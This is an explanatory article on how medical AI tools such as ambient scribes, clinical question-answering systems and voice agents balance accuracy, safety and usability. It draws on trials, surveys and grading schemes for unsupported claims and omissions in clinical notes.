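# Trade-offs between safety and usability in high-stakes AI outputs

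## The tools, the people who rely on them, and the terms

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and many doctors now use tools built on them every day. Some of these tools draft the record of a visit, some answer a doctor's questions about treatment, and some talk with patients by phone. Developers want the outputs to be reliable, because errors can harm patients, and they want people to be able to use them when they need them. These aims can conflict. Extra checking takes time that a doctor may not have during a visit, and a tool that only repeats what it can trace to a source will leave out inferences the doctor would find useful. Lawyers or engineers who act on generated text under a deadline face much the same problem, though in medicine the errors can injure people and doctors have little time to catch them.

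The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and early February, found that 72% of US physicians who answered the question used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% is looser because it also counts the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a November survey by Doximity in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily, with use spreading from paperwork into clinical decisions. Doximity, an online network for doctors, offers its own AI tools, so it has an interest in reporting high use.

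### A scribe in the consulting room

A 61-year-old woman sees her family doctor because climbing stairs leaves her short of breath. With her agreement, the doctor uses a phone to record their conversation and the examination. Soon after she leaves, a draft note is waiting in her electronic health record, the digital file of her care over time. The doctor is using an ambient scribe, a tool that drafts the clinical note from the audio of a medical visit.

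Many clinicians divide a note into four parts, called SOAP after their initials. The subjective part holds what the patient reports, such as three weeks of breathlessness but no chest pain. The objective part holds what the clinician measured or observed, such as blood pressure, swollen ankles and a crackling sound in the lungs. The assessment is the clinician's judgment of what is probably wrong, in this case perhaps heart failure. The plan might be a blood test, a heart scan and a return visit in a week. A reader can check the subjective part directly against the recording. The objective part and the assessment are harder to check, because a finding is in the recording only if the doctor says it aloud, and doctors often don't voice the reasoning behind an assessment.

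The doctor is the first user of the draft, and she has perhaps a few minutes to review it before the next patient. Otherwise the note waits until evening. AI Engineer's *From Ambient Documentation to Clinical Intelligence* (2026) is a write-up of a talk by Chaitanya Asawa, who leads engineering for decision support at Abridge, one of the larger scribe companies. Asawa estimates that clinicians often spend about two hours a day on notes, some of it after work in what the profession calls "pajama time". The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, and is then responsible for it. A mistake she misses can affect the bill, which the note supports, and the next clinician's understanding of the patient's history. That clinician is sometimes in another health system, where staff have no way of knowing what happened in the room.

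Trials suggest that AI scribes help doctors but still make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial in which Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual note-writing in outpatient visits. Measures of burnout improved somewhat with both scribes, but both produced clinically significant inaccuracies. AI Engineer's *AI in healthcare*, a guide for software engineers, describes a 24-week randomized trial with 66 practitioners in one health system. Practitioners spent less time on notes and reported less exhaustion when they had the tool. But the participants were volunteers and early adopters, and a language model, rather than a panel of clinicians, scored the quality of the unedited notes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of the notes than about the tool's effect on doctors' working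 days.

AI scribes are more widely adopted by institutions than by individual doctors, since a hospital can have a scribe that most of its doctors don't use. In a 2026 survey of health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 68% had adopted AI note-taking. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) gives a similar share, 62.6%, for US hospitals that used records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, in June 2025. That study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one. In a January 2026 Doximity survey, 29% of doctors used a scribe or another voice tool for documentation.

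### A question during the visit

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient during care. It need not involve AI, and even a simple reminder counts. It is also much older than language models, which have changed the kind of question a doctor can ask. In the 1970s, the HELP system at LDS Hospital in Utah already connected decision support to incoming patient data.

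Suppose a man comes to the clinic with a fever ten days after chemotherapy. His doctor asks the software, "Does this patient meet the criteria for febrile neutropenia?" The term means fever in someone with very few neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and it can become dangerous within hours. The question, an example from Asawa's talk, leaves out most of the information needed to answer it. The system has to find the man's recent blood counts in his health record, consider what he has said during the visit, and apply the medical guidelines to both.

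The doctor needs the answer while the patient is still there, preferably before the conversation moves on. The doctor accepts or ignores the answer without signing it, and formal approval comes a step later. In Abridge's product, any orders the software prepares wait for a clinician's signature. A wrong "no" could send the patient home with an infection his body cannot fight, while a wrong "yes" could put him in a hospital bed on antibiotics he does not need.

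Use of such tools has grown quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, of how US clinicians use OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management. Clinicians frequently asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they often know too little to notice a wrong answer.

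### A call to a patient at home

*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) defines generative AI voice agents as conversational systems, powered by large language models, that understand and produce natural speech in real time. Health systems can use them for routine calls that staff have no time to make.

An AI voice agent phones a retired teacher who had a cataract removed last week and asks how the eye is doing. He says that it is a little red and that things look mistier than they did on Tuesday. This may be ordinary healing, or it may be an infection inside the eye, which can destroy his sight within days. The agent can reassure him, ask another question or pass the call to a nurse, but it has to start speaking almost at once or the silence will feel wrong. Pennic (2026), in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time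 Bedside Intuition*, reports the vendor's own figure of 278 milliseconds for the conversational latency of one such product.

Here the patient is the user, and he acts on what he hears without a clinician checking it first. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that directly reviewing every output before delivery may not be feasible in this setting, because no member of the clinical team is present in each conversation. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the agent recognizes the calls that need a human and transfers them. If it wrongly reassures the patient, he may not call anyone until it is too late.

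Live supervision is possible on a small scale. AI Engineer's guide cites a 2024 study of Dora R1, a telephone assistant for follow-up after routine cataract surgery, in which an ophthalmologist supervised the calls in real time. Supervising every call this way in a regular service would cancel most of the intended labor savings. The study also excluded people who did not speak English and people with hearing or cognitive difficulties, so its results do not show whether the assistant suits everyone it might call.

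### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes in all the text so far, which for a scribe includes the transcript of the visit, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the note is complete. Developers train the model to calculate these probabilities, first on vast amounts of existing text and then on examples and ratings of good answers.

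This procedure easily produces fluent prose, because the model has learned from so much of it, but it less reliably produces statements that are supported. The transcript shifts the probabilities strongly toward what people said in the room, but patterns from training still have some influence. Many notes about breathlessness contain a phrase like "lungs clear", so the phrase is a likely continuation even after a visit in which nobody listened to the patient's chest. The resulting sentence reads just like a true one, because the same procedure produces both. Some tools first retrieve records or guidelines and add them to the model's input. This helps, but the model still composes a new answer, which may depart from those sources.

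Other errors in a note begin before the language model does anything. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026), a paper by hospital researchers with a co-author from the scribe vendor Suki, separates transcription mistakes from unsupported statements. Transcription tends to fail on accents, background noise and several people talking at once. Unsupported statements more often come from the language model, its instructions or its training data. The paper also lists screens that make the draft hard to review as a cause, because they let through errors the clinician could have caught.

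### Accuracy, safety and usability

Factual accuracy is whether an output's statements are true, or true to its source. The two can differ, as when speech recognition turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty" and the resulting note matches its transcript but is wrong about the patient. An unsupported claim, which many people call a hallucination, is a statement in an output that its source does not back. Such a claim can still be true. If a scribe adds "no chest pain" to the note of a patient whom nobody asked, the patient may well have had none, but a later reader will assume somebody asked. An omission is relevant information that the source contains and the output leaves out.

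Safety is how unlikely an output is to lead to harm if someone relies on it. Usability is whether the intended person can understand, check and act on an output in the time and setting they have.

An output can have any two of accuracy, safety and usability without the third. In an invented case, an 80-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes warfarin, which prevents clots and so lowers her risk of a stroke. Her son tells the doctor that she has been off the tablets since they ran out on Monday, and the doctor tells her to start again tonight. A good note would contain the sentence "Son reports patient off warfarin since Monday (ran out); restart tonight."

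If "son" were changed to "daughter", the sentence would be inaccurate but still safe, because nobody's treatment depends on which of her children spoke. A nurse could also read it and act on it as quickly as before.

If the sentence mentions the son again but ends at "Monday", it is shorter, clear and still true. But a colleague who relies on it may conclude that a doctor stopped the drug on purpose, and leave the woman without protection against a stroke. A developer who counts only false statements will never find this omission.

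The remaining failure requires a longer sentence: "Collateral history from the son (pharmacy data pending) indicates an interruption, dating from Monday and attributable to exhaustion of supply, of vitamin K antagonist therapy, with resumption this evening per the discussion above." The sentence is accurate, and a reader who works through it will do the right thing, but a nurse with half a minute between patients may not work through it. This failure is less cleanly separated from safety than the definitions suggest, because the sentence's length makes people skip it, and skipping it might do harm even though relying on it does not.

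### Quality, latency and cost

Developers have limited means of improving any of this. In a talk written up by AI Engineer, Asawa names the engineering objectives as quality, latency and cost, and links them to Abridge's aims of saving lives, time and money. Latency is the time between a request, or the end of someone's speech, and the system's response. It is partly a usability issue, because even a perfect answer about febrile neutropenia is of little use after the patient has gone home.

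Improving one of these often worsens another. A larger model, or a second model that checks the first one's work, may remove errors, but the user waits longer and the company pays for more computing. Even when a patient's life is at stake, cost matters at high volume. Asawa reports that Abridge handles medical conversations at a rate of 100 million a year, so a check that costs one cent per conversation would add a million dollars to the annual bill. For some tools, time is the tighter limit. A voice agent that paused for a minute would lose the call, whereas a scribe can spend a minute on a draft while the doctor sees the patient out.

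## Recognising when a correct output is a failure

*What It Takes to Be a Clinician-Builder at Abridge* (Nedoszytko, 2026) gives the example of a patient who arrives in an emergency department with a bleeding cut on the scalp. Abridge's software looks for clinical trials the patient could join and finds a perfect match, a study of machine-learning methods for assessing bleeding. Nedoszytko points out that nobody asks a bleeding patient in a chaotic emergency department to join such a study. Nedoszytko practiced as a cardiologist before joining Abridge and now works on trial matching, among other things.

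The patient meets the trial's entry criteria, so a program that checked the match against them would pass it. But consenting to research means hearing what the study involves, thinking about it and feeling free to refuse, and someone bleeding from the head can do little of that. The doctor also needs to close the wound. The example comes from a company blog post for clinicians who might want to build such tools, and the post gives no figures on how often these matches appear.

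An output that is accurate but does not suit the clinical situation has no established name. "Clinically awkward" will do, though it understates some cases. The trial match, for example, came at the wrong moment. Other accurate outputs have the wrong format for the task, run too long or lose the nuance of what the clinician thought, and some leave the reader unable to act on or check them. Real outputs often contain plain errors as well, so telling which problem a user is complaining about takes some care.

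### The wrong format for the task

KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation center in Ontario, wanted to reduce the time its occupational therapists spent on paperwork. The therapists jot down "scratch notes" during a session, sometimes only a few words, and turn them into SOAP notes afterwards. For this task, ten therapists tried Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot and a small language model that the project team had trained on thousands of the center's old notes, using each for three weeks. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed these ten before and after the pilot and another ten clinicians once.

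One therapist's notes were mostly updates from families, which belong in the subjective section. The tool left that section empty and put the updates in the plan. Every sentence may have been true, but a colleague checking the plan for what to do next would have found the families' updates instead.

Other complaints were about factual errors. When a therapist wrote that a child was anxious, the tool wrote that the child *has anxiety*, which reads as a diagnosis, and the therapist told the interviewers they could not say that. Another therapist's recommendations disappeared from the notes. A developer who checked only for accuracy would want to catch both the unsupported claim and the omission. Kupferschmidt and colleagues did not count the complaints of each kind, so their study can't show how much of the therapists' disappointment came from awkwardness alone.

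The tool also needed input in a form that many therapists did not use. Some who normally scribbled notes or relied on memory now wrote a second, fuller set just for the model. A few wrote these almost in SOAP format, which left the model little to do. One therapist concluded that anyone typing anyway might as well type the SOAP note. Others thought the main problem was duplication rather than writing notes, because their records software made them document the same visit in a pre-assessment form, a SOAP note and a consent form.

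The study took place at one center, did not measure time, and used models much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model would probably keep a family's update out of the plan, but the therapists would still have to type its input.

Letters to insurers show the problem with fewer outright errors. US insurers often require prior authorization, which means that a doctor must write to justify a treatment and the insurer must approve it before agreeing to pay. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three commercial models each write letters for 45 invented cases in five specialties, 135 letters in total. They scored the letters on a rubric that covered such things as the diagnosis code, the doses, the argument for the treatment and the record of earlier treatments. All three models averaged more than 97% of the available points.

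Awan and Raza then looked for the administrative details that insurers use to process a request. Only 45 of the 135 letters contained a billing code for the treatment, 19 gave the place of treatment, and only 12 stated how long the authorization should last.

The models received the diagnosis, the drug, the dose and the patient's history but no billing codes, so these gaps are not omissions. A program that compared each letter with its source would have found nothing missing, but the letter might still have gone unprocessed. Nobody knows how many would have, because Awan and Raza did not send the letters to insurers. They found no invented clinical facts, although they checked only five letters in detail. They also note that a medical practice already has the billing codes in its software, so a developer could fix much of this by connecting the model to that software.

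### Longer notes with less in them

At a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany showed how notes had changed with ambient scribes (Yazdany, 2026, *AI and the Clinical Note*). A typical patient history from before the scribe was three short lines covering two skin lesions, some joint pain after activity and normal blood pressure at home. A typical history from the scribe ran to several paragraphs and included a trip to Asia, a blackened toenail and a Chinese medicine provider's advice on meal times. Some of this may matter for a patient with lupus, but the next doctor has to read all of it to find out. The average note in Yazdany's data grew much less, by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters.

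The treatment plan became shorter and lost the reasoning behind its instructions. In a plan written without the scribe, Yazdany explained that the priority was to reduce the patient's exposure to steroids. The patient would take 5 mg of prednisone, a steroid, for a month and then try to come off it. Meanwhile, she would try a higher dose of another drug and return to the old dose if her stomach trouble came back. The scribe's plan is a list of instructions, such as "Decrease prednisone to 5 mg daily". A colleague reading it could not tell whether 5 mg was the final dose or a step toward stopping. The two plans may come from different visits, so they are an example of what can be lost, not a measure of how much the scribe left out.

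The missing reasoning is the scribe's omission only if Yazdany explained it aloud during the visit. Otherwise, the scribe reported the visit correctly, but the note is still a poor guide for the next doctor.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested a version of the idea that length itself causes the trouble with long notes, using language models as the readers. The question matters because software increasingly reads the records it helps to write. The researchers took the records of 300 hospital admissions, all from before the arrival of language models, and had models write the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. They then inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes into each record, in amounts from 5% to 50% of the final text, and had the models repeat the task. For comparison, they inserted equal amounts of either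 text copied from the human notes or standard boilerplate.

The copied text and the boilerplate did little damage to the models' accounts, but the AI-written summaries made them worse. The more of these summaries a record contained, the worse the accounts became. When they made up half the record, a language model scoring accuracy on a five-point scale rated the accounts 0.47 points lower than when copied snippets made up half. On a separate measure of similarity to the doctor's own account, all seven models tested did slightly worse. The effect was modest, about half the variation between one model's two attempts at the same summary.

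The damage therefore came from something in the content of the AI summaries, not from their length or AI style. When the researchers had a model reword copied notes without changing their content, the later accounts were no worse. Length may still matter for a doctor with only two minutes to read, because every extra paragraph, even a harmless one, uses some of that time. Liu and colleagues had no human readers, so their result provides little evidence about this.

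### Answers people cannot act on or check

The most thorough evidence that good answers can fail their users comes from a University of Oxford trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios to treat as if they had happened at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

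When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

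The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Across the whole trial, the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions. Only 34% of the suggestions were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking those out.

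Some of this was plain inaccuracy. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The trial doesn't separate the effects of awkwardness and error, but it does show that a model's accuracy alone can be a very bad guide to what people achieve with it. Exam-style questions on the same conditions did not predict the participants' results well, and neither did tests in which another language model played the patient.

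The three models date from 2024, and later ones are far more capable. A model that asked better questions might close much of the gap. Later research is relevant to this possibility but does not repeat the trial. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticize a different study, which reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They object that the model had to choose one of four lettered answers and could not ask questions. Bean and colleagues put no such limits on their participants' conversations, so the objection does not apply to the Oxford result.

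People also need to know what to do next. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) argues that when people use a model to decide how urgently they need care, their safety depends on the concrete action it recommends. Urgent-sounding language is not enough. "This could be serious and you should consider seeking care" may be true, but it doesn't tell a frightened person whether to go to a pharmacy or call an ambulance.

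More complete answers can be harder to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence. But all ten laypeople were students or graduates, and people with less education would probably have found the answers even harder.

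An answer that nobody can check is a problem even when it is right, because readers cannot tell it from a wrong one. *Utility of Large Language Models for Health Care Professionals and Patients*, a 2024 test of early chatbots on questions about stem cell transplants, found that readers often could not verify the answers, which lacked specific and current references. Many medical tools now cite their sources, but a long list of sources may be almost as unhelpful as none.

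An experiment with 46 physicians illustrates this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes how they made decisions about skin conditions with help from a model whose answers or citations were sometimes wrong. The researchers excluded the 11.3% of eligible questions for which the model had cited more than five passages, because they thought the reading would burden participants too much. The model was right on 89.6% of the excluded questions and 86.4% of the rest, which is not a significant difference. About one answer in nine was therefore about as reliable as the others but came with more reading than the researchers thought reasonable for study volunteers, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have less time to do it.

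### Failure or taste

A skeptic could accept all these examples and still say that an accurate output is a success and the rest is a matter of taste. Some of the evidence supports this. The therapists at KidsAbility had each built up their own templates and habits over the years, so no single note could have pleased them all. One was bothered that the generated text lacked a therapist's own "sound". What counts as too long also depends on the reader, since an insurer's reviewer might want a long letter that a nurse might hate. In Awan and Raza's study, the model with the longest letters, at 610 words on average, included more of the follow-up plans and other details that insurers look for than the model that averaged 372 words.

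A researcher can find out whether an output is usable by watching what people do with it. A therapist who changes "child" to "client", when every reader would have understood either word, is making a choice of taste. But if the therapist has to move four sentences out of the plan before a colleague can use it, the output has failed, however well it is written.

The Oxford trial passes this test most clearly. Bean and colleagues counted whether people named a relevant condition, which does not depend on how much they enjoyed the conversation. The scalp-wound case passes too, since even a doctor delighted with the match could not have obtained proper consent. The insurance letters are less certain, because the missing codes matter only if insurers delay or reject letters without them. Yazdany's objection to the scribe's plans is partly personal. Yazdany doesn't use them, and explains that writing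 the plan is part of thinking the case through, but another rheumatologist might prefer the list. A developer could settle much of this by giving each version to doctors who had never met the patient and asking what they would do if her stomach trouble came back.

Asking people whether they like a tool is weaker evidence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* the laypeople rated all the chatbots favorably and about equally, while the physicians saw clear differences in quality. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a much larger comparison, offered to 5,960 US adults on Google's health app. Some participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with an ordinary chatbot and others with an agent that led them through set steps. Clinicians rated the two kinds of conversation similarly safe, but participants who used the agent were more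 likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. This suggests that equally safe tools can differ in how well they serve their users. However, participants answered right after the conversation, before they could find out at the appointment whether they were prepared.

### How an awkward output leads to harm

The simplest result is that people ignore the tool. One KidsAbility therapist gave up on it for 50 to 75% of notes because fixing a draft took more energy than writing the note from scratch. That wasted some effort but probably harmed no one, since the therapist knew what had happened in the session. Ignoring a tool is more dangerous when its output contains information the user doesn't already have. A doctor who has seen several suggestions for clinical trials at absurd moments may stop reading them and miss one that offers a new treatment to a patient with few options. Alert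 fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many unhelpful ones, works the same way.

People may also approve an output without really reading it. At the workshop where Yazdany spoke, Lee (2026), in *AI in Clinical Practice*, described a physician who takes five seconds between patients to sign a scribe's note that is missing a symptom. The five-second figure is illustrative, but a long, fluent note does make it more tempting to sign without reading, so a note that is awkward to check can help a dangerous error get through.

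Another danger is that the reader misunderstands the text. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back. The doctor may not be worried, and may mention it only because the patient keeps asking. Without that context, a model summarizing the note can turn a true statement into an unsupported claim that the doctors are actively considering a recurrence.

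The researchers added tentative diagnoses to the hospital records and had the models summarize the records. The main model included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. It nearly always kept the diagnosis tentative, and the usual quality scores did not change noticeably. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that the record did not support the diagnosis in 14 of them. Seven of those 14 diagnoses appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These numbers are small, and the harm is one clinician's prediction.

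People may also replace an awkward tool with one that their employer has not approved. In *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, Handler (2026) sees the popularity of OpenEvidence as a sign that doctors often bypass their IT departments. The article introduces the *State of Clinical AI Report (2026)*, a review by ARISE, a research network based at Stanford and Harvard. In that review, Goh, Rodman and colleagues (2026) conclude that clinicians value AI for reducing administrative work but that researchers have seldom studied such uses. Handler adds that nearly half of more than 500 studies of medical AI used exam-style questions, while only 5% used real patient data. Few researchers have therefore been in a position to notice when an output is awkward to use.

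Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports on a December 2025 survey of 518 health professionals. Of these, 17% had used an unauthorized AI tool, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which commissioned the survey and sells AI tools to hospitals, found that 45% of the providers who had used one did so mainly for a faster workflow, and another 24% wanted better functions than the approved tools had. Bair and Djulbegovic, two resident physicians who write about AI in hospitals, likewise conclude that people will turn to unofficial tools if the official route is too slow or too hard to use.

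The survey is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Only about 90 of the respondents had used an unauthorized tool, and someone whose hospital offered no AI could also have answered "faster workflow". The survey also didn't measure harm to patients. The risk is that a hospital cannot check or correct a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

### The case for keeping the count to dangerous errors

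A serious objection to calling all these outputs failures is that the label groups dangerous errors with minor ones. Yazdany also described a patient who had suffered serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." That error seems to matter far more than a misplaced family update.

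A single total of failures can mislead. Suppose reviewers read 100 notes from each of two scribes. One scribe produces 30 clumsy notes and no dangerous ones, while the other produces ten clumsy notes and five with a wrong dose. The second scribe has half as many failures but is a much worse choice. A team trying to lower its total will also be tempted to start with the clumsy sentences, which are more common and easier to fix. Dangerous errors are common enough to need attention. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* covers a test of 31 models on 100 real primary care cases, published in January 2026, in which even the best models made between 12 and 15 severe errors per 100 cases.

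Evaluations should count both kinds of failure, grade each one by severity, meaning how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and report the grades separately so that tidy sentences can't offset a wrong dose. Leaving out awkward outputs would also hide dangers. Judged on accuracy alone, the models in the Oxford trial were nearly perfect at naming conditions, yet the people who relied on them did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

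Grading is hard because the harm depends on the situation as well as the wording. The trial suggestion is trivial if the doctor can dismiss it at a glance, but less so if it covers the patient's allergies on the screen. Experts will also disagree with the labels they are given, as the clinician in Liu and colleagues' study did with ten of the 24 added diagnoses. Grading also takes clinicians' time. A small team with only a few hours of that time might reasonably check for wrong doses first, as long as it does not record notes it never checked for awkwardness as successes.

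## Setting how far an output may go beyond its source

A team has to define support before it can count the unsupported claims in a note. Abridge's white paper on its scribe, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, describes a visit in which the conversation covers continuing a patient's metformin and monitoring HbA1c. Metformin lowers blood sugar, and HbA1c is a blood test that estimates average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The note includes the word "diabetes", although nobody says it during the visit.

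A tool that may only restate its source would have to leave out the word "diabetes". Most doctors would probably want it included, because without it the note lists a drug and a test but not the disease that explains them. Abridge calls this a reasonable inference, but it could be wrong. Doctors also prescribe metformin and monitor HbA1c in patients with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but not enough for a diagnosis of diabetes. If the inference is wrong, the next doctor or an insurer might treat the patient as having a disease that nobody has diagnosed.

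### Support and severity

Abridge grades each factual claim in a note on two scales. The scale for support has five levels:

- Directly supported: the claim matches the transcript, with no meaningful deviation or assumption.
- Reasonable inference: the transcript does not state the claim, but other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident drawing it from the transcript alone.
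- Questionable inference: the claim is plausible, but so are other interpretations, and most clinicians would not feel confident.
- Unmentioned: the transcript neither states the claim nor gives any basis for inferring it.
- Contradiction: the claim conflicts directly with the transcript.

The severity scale applies only to claims without direct support. A claim is major if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm the patient's care or would have a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. It is moderate if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would make little or no difference even if never corrected.

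To see how the scales work, suppose a man visits his doctor about a cough. He says it started two weeks ago at his nephew's wedding and gets worse when he lies down. He takes lisinopril, and his blood pressure has been good on it. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and nobody mentions allergies. Five sentences from an invented note might receive these grades:

| Sentence in the note | Basis in the transcript | Support | Severity |
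|---|---|---|---|
| "Cough for two weeks." | The patient says so. | Directly supported | Not graded |
| "History of high blood pressure." | He takes lisinopril and mentions good blood pressure on it. | Reasonable inference | Minimal |
| "Cough probably due to acid reflux." | The cough is worse when he lies down. | Questionable inference | Moderate |
| "No known drug allergies." | None. | Unmentioned | Major |
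| "Cough began at niece's wedding." | It was his nephew's wedding. | Contradiction | Minimal |

The wedding sentence has the worst possible grade for support, but it hardly matters. Nothing in the transcript contradicts the allergy sentence, but a colleague who relied on it could give penicillin to someone who is allergic to it. Reviewers might well dispute some of the grades. For example, heart failure can also make a cough worse at night, so a reviewer might call the reflux sentence major.

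Abridge's white paper defines severity by what would happen if nobody corrected the claim, but it also treats subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, as especially severe because they are hard to notice. These criteria can conflict. A tenfold overdose would do more damage than a small one if uncorrected, but a pharmacist is also more likely to stop it. A team borrowing the definitions should settle this ambiguity. A larger gap is that both scales start from a sentence in the note, so they cannot grade an omission.

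### Where strict judges and clinicians disagree

Once a team has a rule for what counts as support, it can apply that rule with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such judges often count good clinical reasoning as hallucination. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so benefits if measured error rates fall.

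Their method extracts a list of facts from the transcript and a list of claims from the note, then classifies each claim as supported or hallucinated. A claim is supported if it is a direct statement, a paraphrase or a medically reasonable inference, and hallucinated if it has no basis in the facts or contradicts them. The method has no equivalent of Abridge's middle level, the questionable inference, so the judge has to classify every doubtful claim as either supported or hallucinated.

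The researchers compared two judges on notes from 100 visits. The strict one rejected any claim that the transcript did not state explicitly. The more permissive one could accept standard summary phrases and inferences a trained clinician would draw, and it could consult databases of medical terms. It still had to reject any drug, dose, frequency or duration without an equivalent in the facts, any test nobody had mentioned, and any contradiction. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% according to the strict judge, 9.1% according to the permissive one, and 10.4% according to human annotators.

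Part of this difference has little to do with inference. In the visit that the paper prints in full, a man takes Zestril for his blood pressure, and the strict judge rejected the note's "lisinopril", the drug's generic name. It also rejected "nausea without emesis" because the man had said "vomiting" rather than "emesis". A developer can forbid new facts but allow new wording, and almost any sensible rule would allow both phrases.

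Other disagreements concerned real inferences. The doctor in that visit stopped the man's ibuprofen and ordered a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never named a diagnosis. The note's assessment was "peptic ulcer disease", which the strict judge rejected and the permissive one accepted. Vachhani and colleagues do not report how much of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came from inferences and how much from vocabulary.

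The permissive judge also accepted claims that look doubtful. It passed "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although nobody in the transcript measures them. It also passed a suggestion to consider a specialist referral if the man's symptoms persist, which is good practice but was not the doctor's plan. The note also gives him a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, and the man said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. The paper's claim-by-claim comparison omits this claim. The judge's average is close to the annotators', but that does not show that they rejected the same claims.

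Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the instruction more cleanly in *One note in three*. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools. They ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors of every kind, including omissions, and a second stage of models decided which to count.

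For 1,295 of the possible errors, the researchers changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to dismiss an error if there was any defensible way to do so, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Fox and colleagues do not claim either figure is the true one. However, two clinicians who looked at 13 of the dismissed errors, without knowing they had been dismissed, judged all 13 genuine. The models had rated these 13 as important, so they are not typical of everything dismissed.

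### What the published error rates count

The largest set of sentence-level ratings is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. They ran 18 experiments, most of which tried a different prompt or workflow for writing notes with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each experiment used 25 transcripts of simulated consultations, producing 450 notes in total.

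Fifty doctors took part in the checking. For each note, two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript to find unsupported claims, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained an unsupported claim, and 84 of those claims (44%) were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), of which 286 (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported claims are more likely than omissions to affect care. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the doctors found about 64 major omissions per 100 notes, compared with 19 major unsupported claims. A team that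 worked only on unsupported claims would have left most of the major errors in place.

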